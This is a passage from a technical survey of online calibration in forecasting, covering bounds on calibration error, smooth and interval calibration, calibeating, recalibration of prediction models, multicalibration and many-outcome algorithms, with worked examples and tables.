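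The running time is at most of order T^(7/2) log T. Most of it is spent computing D(x), because the forecaster tries about √T candidates a day and copies the state of all the games, with their history, for each one. For 1,000 days this is a few hundred billion steps, ignoring constants. Zhang aimed only for a polynomial bound and chose simple methods over fast ones, so the running time can probably be reduced. Foster's rule from 1999 needs only a few operations per bin each day, so it remains the better choice for any practical number of days.

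Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3 in October 2026. They simplified the labeller's strategy from four phases to two, which left few enough conditions for them to search for good parameters by computer and then verify the result rigorously. Their labeller leaves at most about k^0.0083 × s^0.9575 signs after s rounds on k cells. They also cut the number of games that the forecaster plays from order (log T)² to order log T. If the labeller's two exponents add up to 1 − ε, the calibration error is of order

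T^((2+ε)/(3+2ε))

Their ε is about 0.034, which makes the exponent 0.662942288. Unlike Zhang's forecaster, theirs relies on the minimax step, so it does not come with an efficient algorithm.

The table shows what the bounds amount to over a million days if one ignores all constants and logarithms.

| Bound on the calibration error | Exponent of T | Value for a million days |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, from a fair coin | 0.5 | 1,000 |
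| Lower, from nested boards | 0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower, from a pointer who ignores the signs | 0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Upper, from stored bias | 0.662942288 | 9,500 |
| Upper, from approachability on a grid | 0.666667 | 10,000 |

The improvement in the upper bound is tiny in practice, since the new bound would take about 10^81 days to fall to half the old one. It matters because T^(2/3) had looked like a natural limit, as both Hart's argument and Blackwell's lead to it. Better labellers could lower the exponent further, but because ε is less than 1, the exponent given by Dai and Fishelson's formula stays above 3/5. Closing the gap to 0.54389 would therefore require a better conversion, a stronger adversary, or both.

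### The exact rate for smooth calibration

For smooth calibration, which uses only test functions with slope at most 1 and values between −1 and 1, the exponent is known to be exactly 1/2. As Ji and Gu recount, Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024 that a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error to order √T. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a simple deterministic algorithm that guarantees a calibration distance of at most 2√T + 1, where the calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. The smooth error is at most twice this distance, so the algorithm also keeps it to at most 4√T + 2.

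A fair coin does not show that this rate is the best possible. If it has rained too often, the forecaster can offset the surplus by saying 51 percent instead of 50 for a while, because smooth test functions take nearly the same value at both forecasts. Qiao and Zheng showed that such small adjustments keep the smooth error against a fair coin below a power of log T. They obtained a lower bound of order T^(1/3) by combining the coin with early stopping.

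In November 2026, Ji and Gu raised the lower bound to order √T by constructing an adversary against which these adjustments add a lot to the calibration error. Let S be the sum of all residuals so far, and let r = √T/3.

1. As long as S is between −r and r, the adversary makes it rain with probability q = 1/2 + S/(4r).
2. Once S reaches r or −r, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, rain if S is positive and dry weather if it is negative. S can then never move back towards zero.

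With T = 900, r is 10. If S is 4, the chance of rain is 60 percent, and a forecaster who wants to reduce S has to say more than 60 percent. The test function 1/2 − p detects this. If the forecaster says 61 percent, the expected residual is −0.01 and the test function equals −0.11, so their product adds 0.0011 to the weighted sum. If the chance of rain were always 50 percent, the same adjustment, saying 51 percent, would add only 0.0001.

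In general, let A be the weighted sum for the test function 1/2 − p. On a day with forecast p, the expected changes are

change in A: (q − p)² − S(q − p)/(4r)

change in S²: q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + 2S(q − p)

The forecaster can limit the growth of S² only by making S(q − p) negative, which increases A. Adding 1/(8r) times the change in S² to the change in A cancels the terms containing S. The remainder is at least q(1 − q)/(8r), whatever the forecaster does. Since q stays between 1/4 and 3/4, the remainder is at least 9/(128√T) a day, or about 0.07√T over the whole game.

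|S| is at most 4r, so S²/(8r) is at most |S|/2. The expected value of A + |S|/2 is therefore at least 0.07√T if the adversary never reaches its second stage. This quantity is the weighted sum for the test function 1 − p or −p, depending on the sign of S, both of which are smooth enough to be allowed. If the adversary does reach its second stage, a constant test function of 1 or −1 gives at least √T/3. Weighing the two cases, Ji and Gu find that the expected smooth error is at least 9√T/155 against every forecaster. This settles the order of growth as √T, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. For a million days, the lower bound is 58, while the deterministic algorithm guarantees at most 4,002.

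The same bound holds for an oblivious adversary that knows the forecaster's procedure. Before the first day, the adversary simulates the game against a forecaster who announces the mean of each day's lottery, then uses the simulated outcomes in the real game. For the few test functions in the proof, the largest weighted sum is a convex function of the forecasts, so randomising around the mean cannot lower its expected value. This step would fail for the ordinary calibration error, because a forecaster has to randomise to keep that error low.

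GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed some of the proof's ideas under the guidance of Ji and Gu, who reorganised the proof and checked its details.

### Interval forecasts

The calibration error can also be made to grow more slowly if the rules allow slightly vaguer forecasts. In Gupta and Ramdas's game, the forecaster may announce an interval, such as 25 to 35 percent, instead of a single number. The forecast then counts as 35 percent if it rains and 25 percent if it stays dry. The interval has to be short, because a forecaster who could say "0 to 100 percent" every day would never have any error.

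Their algorithm finds the same pair of neighbouring bins as Foster's rule, but announces both midpoints as an interval instead of drawing one at random. A wet day then counts towards the upper bin, which has had too little rain, and a dry day counts towards the lower bin, which has had too much.

In the earlier 40-day record, with two bins that meet at 50 percent, the lower bin has 7 wet days too many and the upper bin has 3 too few. The forecaster announces 25 to 75 percent. A dry day reduces the lower bin's excess to 6.5, and a wet day reduces the upper bin's deficit to 2.5. With any single forecast, one of the two outcomes would have increased the error.

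A bin that is in order can get out of order by at most one day, and a bin that is out of order receives only days that help, though the last of them may overshoot by up to one day. No bin's excess or deficit therefore ever exceeds one day, and with N bins

calibration score ≤ 1/(2N) + N/T

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary sees the interval first. With ten bins and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.06, compared with 0.15 for Foster's rule.

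Gupta and Ramdas also prove that no forecaster who announces single numbers on a fixed grid can match this speed. An adversary can force such a forecaster's error to exceed the unavoidable 1/(2N) by an amount of order 1/√T, whereas with intervals the excess is only of order 1/T. The proof uses a criterion by Mannor and Perchet, which applies because there are half-spaces where the forecaster has to randomise between two neighbouring forecasts.

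The difference remains even if the grid is allowed to become finer as T grows. Multiplying the bound by T gives a calibration error of at most T/(2N) + N, which is about √(2T) when N is close to √(T/2). Over a million days, the error is at most about 1,400, with intervals 0.14 percentage points wide. Dagan and colleagues' lower bound implies that no forecaster who announces single numbers can keep the error to order √T, even with randomisation.

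## Adding requirements: accuracy, groups and many outcomes

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can drive the calibration score towards zero, so a low score does not prove skill. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart therefore propose judging experts by the Brier score, the average squared residual. This score includes the calibration error and also depends on how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. A forecaster can guarantee calibration while keeping whatever accuracy an expert's forecasts have.

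### Splitting the Brier score

If a forecaster announced p on n days and it rained on a fraction f of them, the identity used earlier to link internal regret to calibration gives

sum of (y − p)² = sum of (y − f)² + n(f − p)²

Adding this up over all forecast values and dividing by the number of days gives

Brier score = refinement score + squared calibration score

The refinement score is the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast. In the ten-day record from the first section, it rained on half the days in each group, so the refinement score is 0.25. The squared calibration score is 0.04, and the Brier score is 0.29.

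The next table shows three forecasters in weather that alternates between dry and wet.

| Forecasts | Squared calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 percent before dry days, 90 percent before wet ones | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 75 percent before dry days, 25 percent before wet ones | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.5625 |

The last forecaster has the worst Brier score but sorts the days perfectly. Anyone who noticed which outcome went with each of the two numbers could turn these forecasts into perfect ones.

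No forecaster can always lower the refinement score. If each day's weather is a fair coin flip, the score stays near 0.25 however one sorts the days. But suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so a second wet day follows the first with probability 0.9. A forecaster who has noticed this can put the days after a first wet day into a separate group, with a variance of only 0.09. The calibrated procedures described so far make no use of such knowledge. Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without giving up that knowledge.

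### Beating a forecaster by its calibration error

In hindsight this is easy. If it rained on 40 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, every 70 percent forecast can be changed to 40 percent. The days are still sorted into the same groups, so the Brier score falls by exactly the squared calibration score. Foster and Hart call an improvement of this size "calibeating" and show that a second forecaster can achieve it day by day. Each day, the second forecaster hears the first one's forecast b and announces the frequency of rain on the previous days when the first one forecast b.

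The proof compares each day's weather with the average so far instead of the final average. Suppose n − 1 numbers have average m, and an nth number x joins them. The sum of squared deviations from the average then rises by

(1 − 1/n)(x − m)²

The second forecaster pays (x − m)² on that day, which exceeds this rise by (x − m)²/n, or at most 1/n. Over all the days with one forecast value, these excesses add up to at most 1 + ln T. If the first forecaster uses k different values, then

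second forecaster's Brier score ≤ first forecaster's refinement score + k(1 + ln T)/T

With 11 values and 10,000 days, the last term is about 0.011. The bound holds for every sequence of weather and forecasts, and the rule involves no randomness.

Against the forecaster who says 75 percent before dry days, the corrected forecasts are exactly right after one day of each kind. On a short record, the correction can make forecasts worse. It raises the Brier score on the ten-day record from 0.29 to 0.39 when the original forecast is kept the first time each value appears. Pulling early averages towards one half cuts the guaranteed bound on the excess to a quarter, but Foster and Hart prove that no rule can guarantee an excess that shrinks faster than (ln T)/T.

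The number of distinct forecast values has to be small compared with T. If the first forecaster never repeats a forecast, each day forms its own group and the refinement score is zero, which is not a sensible benchmark.

### Staying calibrated as well

The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. They are running averages, which may differ every day, and a third forecaster could then calibeat the second. To stop this, Foster and Hart sort the days by both forecasts at once, the first forecaster's b and the second's own forecast c. Let a(c) be the past frequency of rain on days with today's b and with c. The second forecaster would like to choose c so that, rain or shine,

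(y − c)² − (y − a(c))² ≤ 0

Only a fixed point, where c = a(c), guarantees this, and there may be none because a(c) can jump from one grid value to the next. But the left-hand side equals 2e(y − c) − e², where e = a(c) − c is the average past error. The hedging lottery from earlier keeps the expected value of e(y − c) at or below δ times the expected value of |e|, so the expected value of the left-hand side is at most δ². In practice, the second forecaster runs a separate hedging procedure for each value of b.

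The second forecaster's expected Brier score therefore exceeds the refinement score of the joint sorting by at most δ² plus a term that vanishes as T grows. Splitting a group of days never raises the refinement score, so the joint sorting's score is no higher than that of either forecaster's own sorting. The bound therefore still holds if we replace the joint score with the first forecaster's refinement score, which proves calibeating, or with the second forecaster's, which proves calibration.

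Applying the minimax theorem to the whole game gives another proof. The second forecaster reserves a separate fine grid for each value of b, for instance by encoding b in the last decimal place. Against a known adversary, it announces the nearest point of the grid reserved for today's b. These forecasts are calibrated, as in Hart's proof, and they sort the days at least as finely as the first forecaster's do.

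Brouwer's theorem gives a deterministic version with continuous calibration. In March 2026, Foster and Hart corrected an error in the proof of this version. A bin with soft edges contains different forecasts, so the variance of the outcomes in the bin is not the variance of the residuals. The new proof adds narrower and narrower bins, in which the difference between the two variances disappears.

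A forecaster may also want to calibeat several rivals. Sorting the days by all their forecasts at once works in principle, but ten rivals with 11 forecast values each produce about 26 billion groups. Blackwell's approach needs only one coordinate per rival, equal to the forecaster's squared error today minus that of the rival's corrected forecast. The target is the negative orthant. The forecaster announces an average of the corrected forecasts, weighting each by how far the forecaster is behind that rival. Squared error is convex, so the weighted sum of the coordinates is at most zero whatever the weather. With N rivals, the average shortfall against any of them is therefore at most √(N/T), plus the correction term from before.

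### Recalibrating an existing model

Modern prediction models often have a low loss but poor calibration. In *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg (2024) recalibrate such a model by solving a single approachability game. Each day the model outputs q and the forecaster announces p. The forecaster aims to be calibrated without a much higher loss than the model's. The loss can be any proper scoring rule that changes at a bounded rate with the forecast. A scoring rule is proper if announcing the true probability minimizes the expected loss.

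On the grid 0, 1/m, ..., 1, the vector payoff has the usual m + 1 residual entries and one more entry, the forecaster's loss minus the model's. In the target set, the absolute values of the residual entries sum to at most 1/m, and the loss entry is at most a constant times 1/m². The loss bound can be this strict because, under squared error, a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is r and announces x has an expected loss only (x − r)² above the minimum. The model's expected loss is at least that minimum.

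Each half-space containing this target is defined by a weight on each residual entry and a nonnegative weight on the loss. Suppose the grid consists of tenths, the model's forecast is 70 percent, the weight on the loss is 1, and the residual weights are +0.5 at 60 percent and −0.5 at 70 percent. For a 60 percent forecast and a wet day, the weighted payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 + (0.16 − 0.09) = 0.27. The payoffs for other forecasts and outcomes are computed the same way.

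| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| 70 percent | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| 60 with probability 5/12, 70 with probability 7/12 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

A forecaster concerned only with calibration would give each forecast probability 1/2. Adding the loss shifts some probability towards the model's forecast. In general, the lowest grid forecast incurs no penalty on a dry day, apart from rounding, and the highest incurs none on a wet day. Either a single forecast between them is safe in both cases, or the forecaster can randomise between two neighbouring forecasts. Binary search finds the forecast or pair in about log₂ m steps. Online gradient descent supplies the weights, as in Abernethy and colleagues' forecaster.

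The calibration score is then of order 1/m + √(m/T), and the average excess loss is of order 1/m² + √(m/T). With m near T^(1/3), both are of order T^(−1/3). A coarser grid, with m near T^(1/5), lowers the excess loss to order T^(−2/5) but raises the calibration score to order T^(−1/5). Over a million days, ignoring constants, the first grid gives 0.01 for both, while the coarser grid gives an excess loss of 0.004 and a calibration score of 0.06. An older method by Kuleshov and Ermon ran a separate calibrated forecaster for each interval of model forecasts. Okoroafor and colleagues estimate that it needs more than ten thousand rounds to reduce the excess loss to 0.1, while their own method needs a few hundred.

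### The optimal rate for recalibration

In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (July 2026), Hu, Tian and Yang established that the number of rounds needed to reach both a calibration score of ε and an excess loss of ε² is of order ε^(−3). The bounds stated earlier by Okoroafor and colleagues give ε^(−5), although Hu, Tian and Yang list the earlier result as ε^(−4).

The older algorithm is slower because one learner sets all the weights. That learner's regret, of order √(m/T), counts against both goals, and the loss goal is much stricter than the calibration goal. Hu and colleagues give the calibration weights their own learner. The loss goal is a single number, so it doesn't need one. Another learner sets the weight on each goal, starting with all the weight on the loss and moving in steps of size η, about ε². This slow start adds about 1/(ηT) to the calibration score and nothing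 to the loss, which increases only by a term of order η. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, η is 0.0001 and the slow start adds 0.01 to the calibration score, which is small enough for the calibration goal.

The method extends simultaneous approachability, a framework from February 2026 in which a single sequence of actions must bring several average payoffs into several target sets. Sets that are approachable separately may not be approachable together. For example, a forecaster can keep its average forecast at 20 percent or at 80 percent, but not both. For any weights on the targets, the player needs a mixed action that meets their half-space conditions on weighted average. Okoroafor and colleagues' search between neighbours supplies such an action for recalibration.

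To show that no algorithm is faster, Hu and colleagues use a model whose forecasts always equal the true chance of rain, which cycles through a grid of spacing ε between 1/4 and 3/4. A forecaster who repeats the model's forecasts has no excess loss, but random variation leaves an error at each of the roughly 1/(2ε) values, and the calibration score takes on the order of ε^(−3) days to fall to ε. In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can do better by deviating from the true probabilities to offset past errors. Here each deviation adds its square to the expected loss, so an excess loss of ε² permits an average deviation of at most ε. That is too little to offset the noise if the number of days T is a small multiple of ε^(−3). Recalibration to this accuracy is therefore strictly harder than calibration alone, where the total error can grow more slowly than T^(2/3).

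The forecaster can calibeat at the same speed by chaining the two ideas, first replacing the model's forecasts with past averages and then recalibrating the result. If the model uses at most about 1/ε different values, reaching a score of ε and calibeating to within ε² takes about ε^(−3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, compared with ε^(−4) for Foster and Hart's joint sorting. It remains open whether the result needs a loss with bounded slope. The logarithmic loss common in machine learning does not have a bounded slope, since it grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty.

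### A recipe for any list of requirements

The rivals, the residuals and the model's loss all entered as coordinates of a vector payoff. Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2021), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, turn this into a general method. The player has d losses, each between −C and C, and wants the largest of the d running totals to stay small. The losses may change from round to round, for example with the season. In each round:

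1. Give loss j a weight proportional to exp(η × its running total).
2. Find the mixed action that minimises the weighted sum of today's losses against the worst reply.
3. Play it and update the totals.

The benchmark v for a round is the value at which the player could hold the largest loss if the opponent had to reveal its mixed action first. The player cannot always reach v in a single round. The earlier guessing game, where v is 1/4, is an example. Over T rounds, however, the method keeps every total within

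4C√(T ln d)

of the sum of the benchmarks. For a guesser who has missed 30 heads and 40 tails, with η = 0.05, the method names heads with probability 0.38.

For the proof, let Rⱼ be the running total of loss j minus the benchmarks so far, and let L be the sum of exp(ηRⱼ) over all j. Since eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² when |x| ≤ 1, one round changes L to at most

(1 + 4η²C²)L + η × sum over j of exp(ηRⱼ)(today's loss j − v)

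The weighted sum is convex in the player's action and concave in the opponent's, so the minimax theorem applies to it, although it does not apply to the largest loss. If the opponent moved first, the player could hold every loss to v, which would keep the weighted sum at zero or less. By the theorem, the player can also keep the sum at zero or less when moving first. L starts at d and grows by a factor of at most 1 + 4η²C² per round, so no Rⱼ exceeds (ln d)/η + 4ηC²T. Choosing η to minimize this expression gives the bound.

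Blackwell's strategy weights each coordinate by its distance from the target and controls the sum of squares. Exponential weights concentrate on the worst coordinates, so the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of requirements. Going from a thousand requirements to a million raises the bound by a factor of √2.

### Calibration within overlapping groups

A forecaster may be calibrated overall even if, on days with a 30 percent forecast, the event happens less than 30 percent of the time in winter and more than 30 percent of the time in summer. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap, as winter days and days at coastal stations do. For each group g and forecast value p, let G_g(p) be the sum of the residuals on the days in g with forecast p. The group's calibration error is the sum of |G_g(p)| over p, and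 the multicalibration error is the largest of these group errors.

The recipe needs coordinates without absolute values. A sum of N absolute values is the largest of the 2^N sums that one gets by putting a plus or a minus in front of each term, so each group contributes 2^N coordinates. If the forecaster knew today's chance of rain, it could announce the nearest of N midpoints and keep every coordinate's expected value at or below 1/(2N). With M groups, the recipe therefore bounds the expected multicalibration error by

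T/(2N) + 4√(T(N ln 2 + ln M))

For N = 100 and a million days, this is about 38,000 for one group and 40,000 for a thousand groups.

The forecaster does not have to store 2^N weights. Added up over all choices of signs, the exponentials for group g factor into a product:

W_g = product over all p of (exp(ηG_g(p)) + exp(−ηG_g(p)))

If the forecaster announces p today, the total weight on today's residual is

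V(p) = sum over today's groups of W_g × tanh(ηG_g(p))

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. Groups with large errors have large W_g and so count for more. The rest is the earlier hedging rule with V in place of the average errors: the forecaster randomises between two neighbours where V changes from positive to negative. If V is negative at the lowest forecast or positive at the highest, it announces that one.

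Take a winter day at a coastal station, a grid of 0, 0.2, ..., 1 and η = 0.05, and suppose all totals are zero except these:

| | Forecast 40 percent | Forecast 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total for winter days | +20 | −10 |
| Total for coastal days | −10 | −20 |
| V, without the common factor W_g | +0.30 | −1.22 |
| Probability of announcing it | 0.80 | 0.20 |

After a 40 percent forecast, a dry day would reduce the winter surplus and add to the coastal shortage. These two errors partly cancel in V. At 60 percent both groups have a shortage, so a 40 percent forecast risks less. Group membership may also depend on the forecast. V(p) then includes the groups the day would belong to if the forecaster announced p.

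### Why groups make the problem harder

With N near the cube root of T, the bound is of order T^(2/3), the old rate for ordinary calibration. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) shows that this rate is the best possible for multicalibration, even with only three non-overlapping groups.

The adversary cycles through about T^(1/3) probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 and tells the forecaster each day's chance of rain x. (Hu and colleagues later based their adversary on this one.) The three groups depend on x and on the forecast:

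- forecasts at least η above x
- forecasts at least η below x
- forecasts within η of x

Here η is a small multiple of T^(−1/3). To offset earlier errors, a forecaster has to move away from x. Every day on which it does so falls in one of the first two groups, and in each group the expected residuals all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. If the forecaster does this on B days, one of these groups has an expected error of order at least ηB. For a fixed share of the days, that error is at least of order T^(2/3).

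If the forecaster seldom does it, most days belong to the last group. The intervals around different values of x do not overlap, so the noise from one probability cannot offset the noise from another. Over a million days with 100 probabilities, chance leaves an error of about 38 at each, or 3,800 in total. In general, the total error over T days is of order T^(2/3).

If the groups depend only on the side information and there are few of them, the forecaster can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination, such as winter at the coast or winter inland, and the error grows no faster than for ordinary calibration. But 20 groups can have more than a million combinations. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* constructs a list of about (log T)³ such groups that again forces an error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The groups come from Walsh functions, which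 are patterns of plus and minus ones that can be combined to build any rule of the form "x is above this threshold". Together, the groups detect forecasts that lie systematically above or below x, although none of them depends on the forecast.

| Requirement | Guaranteed error, order | Lower bound, order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 |
| A fixed number of groups based on side information | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 |
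| About (log T)³ groups based on side information | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Three groups that also depend on the forecast | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

The last two rows leave out logarithmic factors. Multicalibration is thus a harder problem than ordinary calibration, but its rate is known almost exactly.

### Many outcomes without a grid

With A possible outcomes, the size of a grid of forecasts grows exponentially with A, and so does the number of rounds needed. Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm of October 2026 uses no grid and does not solve a minimax or fixed-point problem. After each round it stores one new forecast, a weighted average of all outcomes so far, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, from the latest outcome to the earliest. For the next round it announces a probability distribution over the stored forecasts, with the same weights, from the latest forecast to the earliest.

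When the yes/no outcomes are 1, 0 and 1, the stored forecasts are 100, 25 and 78 percent. On the fourth day, the algorithm forecasts 78 percent with probability 0.65, 25 percent with probability 0.22 and 100 percent with probability 0.13.

To see why this is calibrated, consider the forecast stored after day s. It is a weighted average of the outcomes up to day s, so the residuals of those outcomes, with the same weights, add up to zero. Subtracting them from the forecast's later residuals changes nothing. The forecast's total error is therefore the weighted sum of the outcomes after day s minus a similar sum of the outcomes up to day s, apart from small corrections. An adversary can make these two sums very different for some days s, for instance by switching from dry weather to wet, but not for most of them. The weights form a matrix called the discrete Hilbert transform, which is positive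 for later days and negative for earlier ones. Before one scales the weights to add up to 1, the errors of all the stored forecasts sum to at most order T log A. The scaling divides this by about ½ ln T, which leaves a calibration score of order

(log A)/(log T)

Reaching a score of ε therefore takes A^(c/ε) rounds for some constant c. This is polynomial in the number of outcomes for any fixed ε, but halving ε squares the number of rounds. Peng's 2025 algorithm had an exponent of order (1/ε²) log(1/ε). The next table compares the new algorithm with a grid, with every constant set to 1. Since c multiplies the exponent, the actual numbers in the last column could be far larger.

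| Outcomes | Score ε | Rounds with a grid | Rounds with harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10^11 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10^22 | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10^1001 | 10^30 |

So the method suits problems that have very many outcomes and need only modest accuracy, such as forecasting the next word from a large vocabulary. The same bound holds for A separate yes/no events, such as rain in each of A cities, and the method is the first to need only polynomially many rounds in that case.

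The main guarantee weights each forecast in the announced lottery by its probability, and it holds even if the adversary sees the lottery before choosing the outcome. A forecaster who must draw one forecast from the lottery gets the same rates in expectation. Fishelson and Mohri also prove that, for algorithms that average and replay in this way, no other weights improve the bound by more than a constant factor. They reached the algorithm by giving their idea of averaging twice to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, which helped simplify it to harmonic weights and develop the analysis.

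### Prediction sets

Some forecasters announce a set of outcomes instead of probabilities, such as a temperature range that should contain the true temperature on 90 percent of days. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* applies Blackwell's theorem to such sets. Meeting the 90 percent target is not enough, because a forecaster can do so by announcing every possible temperature on 90 percent of days and the empty set on the rest. The payoff vector can include the set's size as a second coordinate.

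The response condition then shows which sizes are possible. Suppose there are ten temperature bands. If the adversary picks one uniformly at random, the forecaster's sets must contain nine bands on average to cover the outcome 90 percent of the time, so no forecaster can guarantee 90 percent coverage with a smaller average size. Real temperatures are usually far more predictable, but a forecaster aiming only for the worst-case target isn't guaranteed to produce smaller sets when they are.
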